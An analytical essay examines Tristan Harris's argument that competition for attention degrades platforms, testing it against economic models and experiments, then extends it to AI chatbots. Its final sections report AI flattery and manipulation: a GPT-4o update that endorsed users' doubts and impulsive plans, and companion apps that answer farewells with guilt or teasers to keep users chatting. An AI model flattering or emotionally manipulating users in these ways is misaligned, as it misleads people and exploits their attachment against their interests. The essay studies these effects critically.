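# The race to the bottom of the brain stem: Tristan Harris's account of competition for attention, and its extension to AI

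## What Harris means by the race to the bottom of the brain stem

Tristan Harris uses the phrase "race to the bottom of the brain stem" to describe how companies compete for people's attention. Harris is an American technology critic who worked at Google as a design ethicist and later co-founded the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. Apps and websites that live on advertising need people's time, which is limited, so Harris argues that each company has to appeal to more basic impulses than its rivals do, whether or not its employees think this is good for users. Since 2023, Harris and Aza Raskin, another of the center's founders, have extended the argument to artificial intelligence companies, which they expect to compete for intimacy.

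An attention economy is a market in which firms earn money from people's time and attention, usually by selling advertising rather than charging users. These firms track engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as time spent, clicks, replies and return visits. *Why Does the Consumer Internet Prey on Our Time?* (Griffith, 2016) calls engagement the most powerful and profitable metric on the web. Engagement doesn't measure satisfaction, so an hour someone enjoyed counts the same as an hour they regretted.

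A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm lowers a standard to keep up with rivals, although most people would be better off if none did. Economists apply the term to governments that cut taxes or pollution rules to attract business. When one government cuts, its neighbours follow, and business ends up roughly where it was, with lower taxes or weaker rules everywhere. Such a race requires a penalty for holding out. Harris described that penalty to Axios in *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019), saying that a company that adopts restraint before the others do "will just get killed" by less scrupulous competitors. In his talks, Harris mostly asserts that competition for attention has this effect, but whether it does is an empirical question.

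### History of the phrase

Harris had the structure of the argument by May 2016, when he published an essay about how technology "hijacks" minds. Tweney's *How Technology Hijacks People's Minds* quotes a passage in which Harris wrote that companies that maximise interruptions create "a tragedy of the commons". Economists use this term for the ruin of a shared resource, here people's attention, by users who each bear only a little of the harm.

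The phrase appeared in print that autumn in Bianca Bosker's *The Binge Breaker* (2016), a profile of Harris in The Atlantic's November issue. The Center for Humane Technology did not yet exist, and Harris was the only employee and funder of an advocacy group named Time Well Spent, which he hoped would do for software what the organic label did for food. He had studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, sold a start-up to Google in 2011, and then written a slide presentation asking Google's designers to respect users' attention. According to Bosker, he sent the slides to ten colleagues, and they eventually reached more than 5,000 employees. Little changed at Google, and he left at the end of 2015.

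Harris brought the phrase to a wider public in April 2017 with his TED talk *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day* (2017), which tied it to particular features of YouTube, Netflix, Facebook and Snapchat. The center followed in 2018. A year later, Nicholas Thompson's Wired article *Tech is "Downgrading Humans"* (2019) described Harris's coinages as so popular that they had become clichés.

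In April 2019, before about 300 people in a San Francisco jazz hall, Harris introduced another term, "human downgrading". It is the center's name for the linked harms it blames on competition for attention: shorter attention spans, loneliness, polarisation, outrage, teenage depression and belief in conspiracy theories. He now presented the race as their common cause. The center's paper, *Technology is Downgrading Humanity*, defends using a single name because reformers who tackle the harms separately end up playing "whack-a-mole". In his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee that June, Harris added that the harms feed one another: shorter attention spans favour short messages about complicated problems, short messages divide people, and divided people reward outrage. That may be right, but a claim that covers so many harms is hard to test. Evidence about teenage depression is barely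 relevant to belief in conspiracy theories, and if one link fails, the others can still seem to support the claim.

*The Social Dilemma*, Jeff Orlowski's 2020 documentary for Netflix, took the argument to its largest audience. Harris is its central interviewee, and the film mixes footage of his 2019 presentation with a fictional story about a teenage boy. In a control room borrowed from the TED talk, three figures, all played by one actor, decide what appears on the boy's phone. They stand for the goals of engagement, growth and advertising. The staging makes an algorithm easy to picture, but it also suggests deliberate scheming, while in Harris's account nobody has to intend the process.

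### The stages of the descent

Harris gave senators the fullest version. The race begins with simple devices for catching attention. In "pull to refresh", the user drags the screen downwards and waits to see whether anything new appears. Often nothing does. Psychologists call this a variable reward, and an unpredictable schedule of rewards reinforces a habit strongly, which is why Harris compares the gesture to pulling the lever of a slot machine. "Infinite scroll" removes stopping cues, such as the end of a page, at which a reader might have put the phone down. Harris calls the result a "bottomless bowl", after an experiment in which people ate 73 percent more soup from bowls that secretly refilled. (The figure deserves caution. Cornell University concluded in 2018 that the experiment's lead author, Brian Wansink, had committed academic misconduct in his research.)

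When every app uses these techniques, they no longer give any app an advantage, so companies next make people want attention from each other. Follower counts and "like" buttons give users a number that may have changed since they last looked, so by following and liking, users help draw one another back. In his Stanford lecture *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, Harris (2017) said that Instagram adopted the follower count from Twitter, and that this small design choice gave everyone a reason to log in daily.

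The next stage of the race involves self-image. Harris told the committee that photo apps with face-beautifying filters hold attention better than apps without them, so the filters spread and teenagers compare themselves with altered pictures of themselves. He blamed this and the constant social feedback for a mental health crisis among teenage girls. His main evidence was that depressive symptoms rose after 2010, as social media spread. This timing suggests a link but cannot establish the cause.

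Algorithms that predict what will hold each user's attention come last. YouTube's system builds a statistical model of a person from clicks, likes and viewing history, compares it with models of other people, and ranks millions of videos by how long each is likely to keep that person watching. Harris calls the model a "voodoo doll". He cited a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations drive 70 percent of the site's traffic. That figure is evidence that people mostly watch what YouTube recommends, but not that they would rather have watched something else.

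The order of the stages is looser than the image of a descent suggests. In the 2017 Stanford lecture, Harris listed habit, then "social psychology", then self-worth, and treated prediction by AI as a separate enhancement. That arrangement seems better, because a recommendation algorithm searches for whichever impulse works on a given person rather than exploiting one in particular. It may end up showing outrage to one viewer and woodworking to another.

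### An example: Snapchat's streaks

Snapchat is a messaging app that in 2017 was, by Harris's account, the main way American teenagers communicated. Its Snapstreaks feature shows two friends how many days in a row they have exchanged messages, and the count resets to zero if either of them misses a day. Harris said in the TED talk that the company gave two people something they don't want to lose. The feature combines people's reluctance to lose what they have with a sense of obligation, because each friend can end a streak the other values. Harris described teenagers who kept up 30 streaks by sending photos of walls and ceilings, and others who gave their passwords to as many as five friends to keep their streaks going during a holiday. He cited no study for this. If his description is accurate, messages with no real content still counted as engagement.

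To see why a rival would copy the feature, suppose a teenager spends an hour a day on each of two messaging apps. One app adds streaks and now gets 80 minutes. The other falls to 40, and its advertising income falls too, so it adds its own streaks and wins the 20 minutes back. Both companies are where they started, but the teenager now has two sets of streaks to maintain. This example is invented, and Harris offered no case of a competitor copying streaks, but he did describe companies copying autoplay. In his account, YouTube starts the next video automatically, Netflix loses some of its share of viewing and does the same with episodes, and Facebook follows with the videos in its newsfeed. The total time people spend can also grow, unlike in the two-app example. Harris quoted the head of Netflix, who had named sleep as one of the company's competitors.

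A member of the Stanford audience asked Harris how anyone could persuade Snapchat to remove streaks. He replied that nobody could, as long as its business depended on attention. He looked instead to the companies that make phones and their operating systems, and to governments, because they can change the conditions for every app at once.

### Addiction, malice and weak will

Harris's argument is not only that phones are addictive, though he often talks about addiction and has called his iPhone "a slot machine in my pocket". In a 2019 Associated Press interview, carried by Sentinel Colorado, he said, "This isn't about addiction, it's not about time." The race is about how competition changes products, whether or not they become addictive. Competition could spread a beauty filter that harms people who use it only now and then, while a monopolist could build a compulsive app without any race.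 The argument also doesn't depend on social media addiction being a medical diagnosis. *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the "Like" Feature on Brain Activity* (Dores, Peixoto and colleagues, 2025) notes that neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals recognises it as a separate disorder.

He doesn't accuse designers of malice either. His best evidence is his own start-up, Apture, which added explanatory pop-ups to news sites. He recruited twelve people with the promise of helping readers learn, but publishers such as The Economist bought the product because it kept readers on their pages longer, so that was what the company had to deliver. Harris told the Stanford students that Mark Zuckerberg faced the same gap between intention and measurement, with far more money at stake. "It's not really about ethics," he told KQED, speaking of firms whose share price depends on attention.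 A Facebook spokesperson told Bosker that the company surveys its users daily and focuses on the quality of their experience, not the time they spend. That reply is relevant to Harris's argument, because if surveys really steer the design, the incentive to maximize time is weaker than he thinks.

Harris usually answers appeals to self-control by saying that "a thousand people on the other side of the screen" work to break it down. He means that there is an imbalance of power, since the company knows what has worked on millions of people, while the user has a vague intention to watch one video. In the Senate, he compared the platforms to therapists, lawyers and priests, who also hold compromising knowledge about the people they serve, and asked that platforms have a similar legal duty to act in their users' interest.

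Nir Eyal, a consultant who wrote a manual on habit-forming products, told Bosker that this amounts to asking companies not to make their products fun. In his view, social media feeds the same appetite as television or novels, and people adapt to every new medium. Harris countered in the TED talk that no team of engineers sat behind the telephone when teenagers gossiped on it in the 1970s. That contrast shows how hard companies try, but not how far they succeed or whether people adapt anyway. Griffith may have made the stronger point against Eyal, which is that leaving a service all your friends use for messages is inconvenient and impractical. That would be true even for a person with perfect self-control.

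### Is it really the brain stem?

Harris means the anatomy at least half seriously. He told senators that companies win by "hacking lower into our lizard brains". The brain stem connects the brain to the spinal cord, and its lowest part regulates breathing and heartbeat, which apps do not compete to control. Harris's phrase draws on the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's "triune brain", in which a reptilian core handles instinct, a mammalian layer around it handles emotion, and a rational cortex sits on top.

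Specialists abandoned this picture long ago. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, call it a misconception that survives mainly in psychology. According to Salon's *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* (2020), they sampled 20 introductory textbooks and found that 14 discussed the evolution of the brain, but only two of those described it correctly. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, explain that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different proportions, so evolution did not stack a human brain on top of a lizard's. The supposed layers also do not work separately, since an emotional response involves the cortex as well as the brain stem, and reasoning and emotion share circuits.

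If anything, the stages Harris describes move up the brain, from the brain stem toward the cortex. Variable rewards can plausibly be linked to the brain stem. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain, the uppermost part of the brain stem, signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and another brain-stem structure regulates them, according to the research background in *Reward and Behavioral Factors Contributing to the Tonic Activity*, a study of monkeys. The brain-imaging studies that Dores and colleagues reviewed found that receiving a like activates part of the midbrain, but also the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. There were only about a dozen of these studies, and none reported checking that its sample was large enough. Social comparison involves still higher regions. In *Increased default mode network activation in depression and social anxiety*,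 volunteers who had answered wrongly showed more activity in the prefrontal cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, when another person had answered correctly.

Harris could drop the anatomy and keep much of his argument. His other favourite line, taken from the biologist E. O. Wilson, is that humans have "Paleolithic emotions, Medieval institutions, and Godlike technology". This requires only that evolution shaped human appetites, such as the taste for sugar and fat, in other conditions, not that the brain is built in layers. Harris could also keep the contrast between quick and considered responses. Steffen and colleagues keep it, though they place it in networks that spread across the whole brain and link the fast responses to learned rules in routine situations, which differ from ancient instincts. On this reading, companies compete to get a reaction before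 the user has considered whether to give one.

That description fits autoplay, pull-to-refresh and outrage well, but it fits streaks and filters badly. A teenager who hands out passwords before a holiday to keep streaks going is planning ahead, and one who spends twenty minutes retouching a portrait may be reflecting too much. As with autoplay, though, they are spending time that they might say, if asked, they would rather not have spent. Researchers can test this claim about preferences with surveys and experiments, without a brain scanner. But the claim doesn't give the race a fixed direction or a lowest point, so an account based on it would have to drop the word "bottom" as well as "brain stem".

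## Does competition for attention make platforms worse?

Harris's argument is easier to test as five separate premises:

1. A platform's revenue rises with the attention it gets, and people have only so much attention.
2. Designs that play on reward, status, fear or outrage capture more attention than designs that don't.
3. When one firm uses such designs, its rivals have to follow.
4. Users end up worse off.
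5. No firm can stop on its own.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. Rivals might copy each other's features and leave users better off, as happens in most markets, or users might be worse off for reasons unrelated to competition.

### A model of the race

Economists usually expect competition to improve products, because people can leave a bad one. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) worked out when competition for attention would make them worse. In their model, every platform is free, earns more the longer a user stays, and chooses a level of "addictiveness", d. The user sees these levels, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her attention among them. Giving a platform an amount of attention a brings her utility u(a, d). A higher d lowers that utility but raises the marginal utility of attention, the gain from spending a little more time,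 so an addictive service is worse to join but harder to stop using. We can picture the user as having a far-sighted self who decides whether to open an account and a short-sighted self who decides how long to scroll.

If a platform sets d too high, the user won't join, and if it sets d too low, she spends her time elsewhere. Which risk matters more depends on how scarce her attention is.

For example, let u = 1 − e^−(a−d), so each extra bit of attention adds less utility than the one before. The user has one unit of attention, and to spend it she gives up other activities worth 0.1. A single platform gets the whole unit even at d = 0, so it gains nothing by raising d. Her net utility is then 1 − e^−1 − 0.1, or about 0.53.

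Now add a second, identical platform. If both stayed at d = 0, she would split her time evenly and get 0.69, because variety is worth something to her. But if one stayed at zero while the other moved to 0.17, she would give the holdout 0.42 units of attention and its rival 0.58. So both raise d, and they stop only where she is about to drop one of them:

2(1 − e^−(0.5−d)) − 0.1 = 1 − e^−(1−d) − 0.1

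The left side is her net utility from using both platforms, and the right side is what she would get from only one. The solution is d ≈ 0.17, which leaves her with a net utility of 0.46. Each platform still has half her time, so neither has gained anything. This is the race Harris describes, including the penalty for a platform that holds out.

The result changes with the assumptions. In the table, each cell gives the level of addictiveness and then the user's net utility.

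| | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Free, 1 unit of attention | d = 0; 0.53 | d = 0.17; 0.46 |
| Free, 9 units of attention | d = 6.70; 0 | d = 3.57; 0.31 |
| Flat fee, 1 unit of attention | d = 0; 0 | d = 0; 0.38 |

When attention is plentiful, a lone platform can get more of it by becoming more addictive, and does so until the user is barely willing to join. A rival protects her in this case, because she can go elsewhere. Platforms that charge a flat fee earn nothing from extra time, so they have no reason to be addictive. Even so, the user is worse off with two paid platforms than with two free ones, because the fees hurt her more than the addictive design does.

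The top left cell also depends on a technical assumption. With one unit of attention, the lone platform earns the same at any level of d that the user will tolerate, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks the level best for her. If it picked the worst, she would get nothing and competition would help her. They show that the assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost money to build, which seems realistic. A lone platform then wouldn't pay for features that bring in no extra time.

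### Evidence from the market

The best record of how platforms respond to each other comes from an antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Meta has no monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for users' time (*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025). The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

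The ruling supports the premise about revenue, since the judge accepted testimony that advertising money follows time spent. It also documents a clearer case of imitation than any in Harris's talks. TikTok reached the United States in 2018, and Meta came to expect TikTok's growth to cost it $3 billion in advertising revenue. Meta then copied TikTok's format of short videos, mostly from strangers and chosen by an algorithm. It added them to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 as "Reels". By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time on posts from friends.

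The judge didn't have to decide whether this made users worse off. He gave other reasons for the change, including faster mobile data, better algorithms and friend lists full of people users no longer know. He thought a well-chosen video was more likely to interest someone than an update from a school friend. Firms copy good features as well as exploitative ones, so imitation alone doesn't show a race to the bottom.

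The scarcity of attention is also decisive in the model, and two experiments bear on that. For Meta's defence, the economist John List paid people $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 percent of the time cut from Facebook and 29 percent of the time cut from Instagram went to offline activities. List and his co-authors all worked for Meta in the case, where it was in the company's interest to show that it had many kinds of competitor. For *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (2022), Aridor, who had no such tie, blocked Instagram or YouTube for one or two weeks on the phones of participants recruited mainly through universities. People without Instagram spent 22.7 percent more time on other social apps, but their total phone use fell.

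So platforms also compete with offline life, which would give even a platform with no rivals a reason to become more addictive. The real market seems to lie between the cases in the first two rows of the table, where the model doesn't predict whether more competition helps or hurts.

### Does outrage hold attention?

The premise about design covers many techniques, but outrage is the easiest for researchers to remove from a feed. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that, for six weeks, hid rude or hateful text from half of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Participants weren't told when the hiding started. The extension removed about 7 percent of what those users would have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 9 percent and the number of ads they saw there by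 27 percent, with weaker effects overall on Twitter and weaker still on YouTube. They also spent 22 percent more time on related sites where the extension did nothing, such as Reddit. Harris would predict this, because a platform that cleans up its feed loses users' time to platforms that haven't.

Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, tried something similar and got a different result. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials there with 100,000 users each. In the second, a filter cut views of offensive posts by 95 percent, and users visited, read and posted as much as before. The trials were large enough to detect very small effects. Usage may have held steady because Nextdoor had little to remove. In the first trial, comments that someone had reported as hurtful made up less than 1 percent of the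 comments people viewed. Members also use their real names and live near each other, and they probably come more for local help, such as finding a lost pet or a plumber, than to argue.

Results can differ between platforms even within one experiment. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five less divisive ways of ranking posts on 9,386 desktop users for six months around the 2024 American election. On average, the changes cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly. Outrage therefore seems to hold attention modestly on some platforms, and a platform can sometimes reduce it without losing usage.

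The evidence is weaker for the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers towards extremism. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the YouTube viewing of about 1,200 Americans in 2020. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group of people who were already resentful about race or gender, and who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) built automated accounts that copied real people's viewing histories and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. The videos these accounts watched were less partisan than those the people had chosen themselves. YouTube had changed its system in 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos, so neither study rules out that the claim was true before then.

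### Are users worse off?

People who use an app for two hours a day might simply like it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022) by paying some people to use social media less temporarily and giving others a tool to limit their own future use. The payments, $2.50 for each hour cut, reduced use by 56 minutes a day, and use stayed lower after they ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. Many people given the tool chose to restrict themselves, which they would have no reason to do if they were content with their use. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. This is probably the best single number in support of Harris on this point. It also implies that people would choose most of their use on reflection, and it doesn't measure how much of that 31 percent is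 due to competition.

Goodman and colleagues estimated the benefit to users at about $3.40 a day for Facebook and $2.10 for Instagram, after subtracting the nuisance of ads. They inferred this from how much people cut their use when paid to. The method counts every minute as one the user wanted, so the figures are too high if Allcott and his co-authors are right that some of that use is unwanted.

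People can also spend more time on particular kinds of content without benefiting from it. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people shown more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. There were signs that they wanted more money to read hateful posts again, which would suggest that the posts drew them in but left them worse off. Posts that were only profane had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than polite ones. Calmer feeds do not always please people, though. Users of the less divisive rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reported slightly worse experiences.

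The dispute over teenagers is harder to settle. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in adolescent depression. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book for Nature, replied that most of the evidence is correlational and that unhappy teenagers may go online more. Orben and Przybylski (2019) found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. That is tiny, but an average can hide serious harm to a minority. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) provide better evidence of a causal effect. They compared American colleges that got Facebook at different dates and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. This result challenges the sceptics, but it also complicates Harris's account, because Facebook in those years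 had no "like" button and few of the features he blames. Some of the harm may come simply from seeing everyone else's social life.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said that compulsive use of their platforms since childhood had damaged her mental health. After hearing weeks of evidence, the jurors thought the companies' conduct had contributed to her injuries. The verdict does not measure the platforms' effect on teenagers in general, and the jury did not need to decide whether competition had driven their design.

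### Can one firm stop?

Facebook came close to testing Harris's argument when it began showing fewer viral videos. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that this change had cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. If Harris is right, we would expect this to have hurt Facebook, but its revenue grew by more than a third that year. Nextdoor had a similar result in trials, where it hid nearly all offensive posts and lost no visits.

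What happened later fits Harris better. Facebook made its cut before TikTok was a serious rival in the United States. Once TikTok was taking its younger users, Facebook went back to video, and the District Court found that Americans now spend most of their time on the site watching it. It seems that a dominant firm could show restraint, but not for long after a strong competitor arrived. This is only one case, and there were several other causes, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

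Ichihashi and Kim add a reason why firms might want outside help. If addictive features are expensive enough to build, every platform earns more under a shared cap on addictiveness than in open competition, because all of them save that expense and none loses users' time to the others. This supports Harris's view that the remedy has to bind everyone at once. It also means companies in such a race should welcome a common rule, so a company that lobbies against one may be gaining from addictive features rather than using them only to keep up with its rivals.

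### Explanations that don't need a race

A platform could also make its users worse off by misunderstanding them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their model has a platform with no rivals and no profit motive. It is designed only to make users happy, but it measures their happiness by engagement. Each user has an impulsive side, which continues to the next post whenever the current one is tempting enough, and a reflective side, which decides whether to open the app.

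Suppose a user wants to see five posts on average. Each of these is worth 2 to her, and every post she sees takes up time she values at 1. If half of all posts trigger the impulse to continue, she sees one unwanted post on average, six posts in total, and gains 4 overall. If the platform finds content that triggers the impulse 80 percent of the time, she sees nine posts and gains only 1. The platform sees that her session is 50 percent longer and concludes that she is happier. At 90 percent, she would see nine unwanted posts and lose 4, so on reflection she would delete the app, which the platform would not expect.

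This explanation and Harris's can both be true, but they imply different remedies. A firm that misreads its users can improve its product on its own by asking them what they valued and ranking posts accordingly. But if competition is the problem, a firm may know exactly what its users want and still not dare to provide it. Facebook's surveys, which its spokesperson cited against Harris, would help correct misreading but would not reduce competitive pressure.

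Other critics think the talk of a race leaves out who owns the companies and who profits. In *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, a review of *The Social Dilemma*, the historian Loeb complains that the film's former insiders take credit for inventions such as the "like" button while insisting that nobody is to blame for the results. He adds that many people would simply call the film's "surveillance capitalism" capitalism. In *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, the sociologist Carrigan finds it "rather impressive" that Harris and Raskin can discuss a race without addressing the political economy of the technology sector, though he still sees value in their talk.

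Ownership does affect the argument. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so shareholders couldn't remove him for accepting lower engagement, and "forced" is too strong a word for his position. Meta also owns both Facebook and Instagram, so it has less reason to make either one take users' time from the other. But the critics' general appeal to capitalism doesn't explain why Nextdoor could hide offensive posts without reducing the time users spend there, while Facebook probably couldn't. An account of each firm's incentives at least tries to explain that difference.

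Netflix is difficult for all of these accounts to explain. It lives mainly on subscriptions, and Ichihashi and Kim name it as a service that charges a price and so should have no reason to be addictive. Yet it optimises its recommendations and plays the next title automatically, as Loeb noticed when *The Social Dilemma* ended, probably because people who watch more are less likely to cancel. The fee in Ichihashi and Kim's model doesn't depend on attention, but Netflix's subscription income does, indirectly, because customers decide every month whether to keep paying. On Kleinberg and his co-authors' account, Netflix may also take long viewing as a sign of satisfaction. Still, a subscriber who watches two good films a month pays as much as one who watches every night, so Netflix has less to gain from each extra hour than Facebook does. That difference has narrowed since 2022, when Netflix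 began selling a cheaper plan with advertising.

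## From competing for attention to competing for intimacy

Harris and Raskin extended the argument to chatbots in March 2023, in a talk called "The AI Dilemma". In the transcript published by The Singju Post, they describe social media's recommendation systems as humanity's "first contact" with AI. Raskin called these systems "curation AI" because they only choose among things that people have made. The second contact is with "creation AI", generative models that produce text, images and speech. Harris expected companies to keep competing for engagement, now by seeking an intimate place in people's lives. He gave the example of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend. Raskin named this the "race to intimacy" and said that whichever chatbot gets the "primary intimate relationship in your life" wins.

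If people have room for only one such relationship, this race would be harsher than the race for attention, because the runner-up would get nothing rather than a smaller share of the day. But it isn't clear that people limit themselves to one. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, to describe their relationships with chatbots. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots about a year later, 42 percent described a supportive companion, 41 percent a tool or assistant, and fewer than 4 percent a romantic partner. More than half described several kinds of use.

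### Attention and attachment

The Center for Humane Technology's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) calls the new market an attachment economy, which profits from people's capacity to bond as the attention economy profits from their time. The center takes the idea from Zak Stein, a researcher who collects cases of psychological harm from chatbots. In its summary of an interview with him, *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, attention concerns where people focus, while attachment concerns who they are, because early bonds become the pattern for later ones. Stein compares capturing attention to substance abuse, which a period of abstinence might treat, and capturing attachment to a bad relationship, which a person has to leave and then grieve for. He worries more about large numbers of people quietly coming to prefer machines to friends or parents than about the delusions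 that make headlines.

Stein also proposes a mechanism based on mirror neurons, which researchers first found in macaques and which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. Stein hypothesizes that long conversations with a chatbot keep this system modelling a mind that doesn't exist, until the user's grip on reality weakens. The center cites no experiment that tests this, and neuroscientists still dispute how much mirror neurons contribute to understanding other minds, but the claim about behaviour doesn't depend on the anatomy, as was also true of the brain stem.

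Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: people try to stay close to someone, suffer when separated, turn to that person for comfort, and gain confidence from the relationship to face the rest of life. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews evidence for all four in users of companion chatbots and finds it least certain for the fourth. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users, however, ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Unlike Stein, De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot can be good for people. He objects to features that exploit it, such as simulated distress when the user leaves, which makes people feel responsible for a chatbot they also turn to for comfort.

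### How a chatbot learns to please

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can come from ordinary training without anyone intending it. Developers have a model write answers to a prompt, then score each answer with several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If users tend to reward agreement, the model becomes more agreeable.

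The weight on each signal can determine whether a flattering answer outscores a frank one, even if nobody has decided to prefer flattery. Suppose that a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. The flattering answer takes the lead once the weight on approval passes 0.4.

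Something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, but it released the update because people in a small trial liked the model. By April 25, 2025, the model was endorsing users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and on April 28 OpenAI began to withdraw it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

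So far this looks less like a race than like Kleinberg and his co-authors' example of a host who refills the bowl because the guest keeps eating. OpenAI misread its users, and competition didn't stop it from correcting the mistake within days. But when a company also chooses between versions by how often people come back, it starts to reward dependence as well as approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the April version had won its trial partly because users were more likely to return to it daily.

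Their account of the following months is better evidence for Harris. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which on the company's own test gave sycophantic replies less than 6 percent of the time, down from 14.5 percent. Many users wanted the old model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that competitive pressure had never been greater and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. But OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests that month, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, when by its count only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

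### What flattery and warmth do to users

People seem to reward chatbots that serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a franker one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher and were more willing to use it again. Saying they would return after one conversation is weaker evidence than actually returning, but the result fits Harris's account.

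Companion apps offer a more direct test, because their users often say goodbye before leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six apps. The paper's abstract describes these farewells as real, but an AI model, GPT-4o, played the users. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional means to keep the user, such as guilt ("I exist solely for you") or a hint at something interesting to come.

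| App | Advertising at the time | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one that sold no premium extras. This fits the idea that incentives matter, although Chai carried advertising and manipulated users less than two apps that didn't. Users create the characters on several of these apps, so some of the possessive replies may come from the role a character plays rather than a company's plan to keep people talking.

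The tactics keep people chatting, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, De Freitas and his co-authors had a chatbot answer a farewell in one of six ways after a 15-minute chat. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average after a polite goodbye, and for 98 seconds when the chatbot said it wanted "to say one more thing". Curiosity, not enjoyment, helped explain the extra time. Anger at the manipulative farewells led people to write more, but not to stay longer. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. A final experiment found that the tactics could also hurt the company, since manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app.

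Companions can also relieve loneliness. In earlier experiments that De Freitas summarises, talking to one helped about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube. Over a week, each day's use brought relief, but the effect didn't accumulate. In another trial he describes, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

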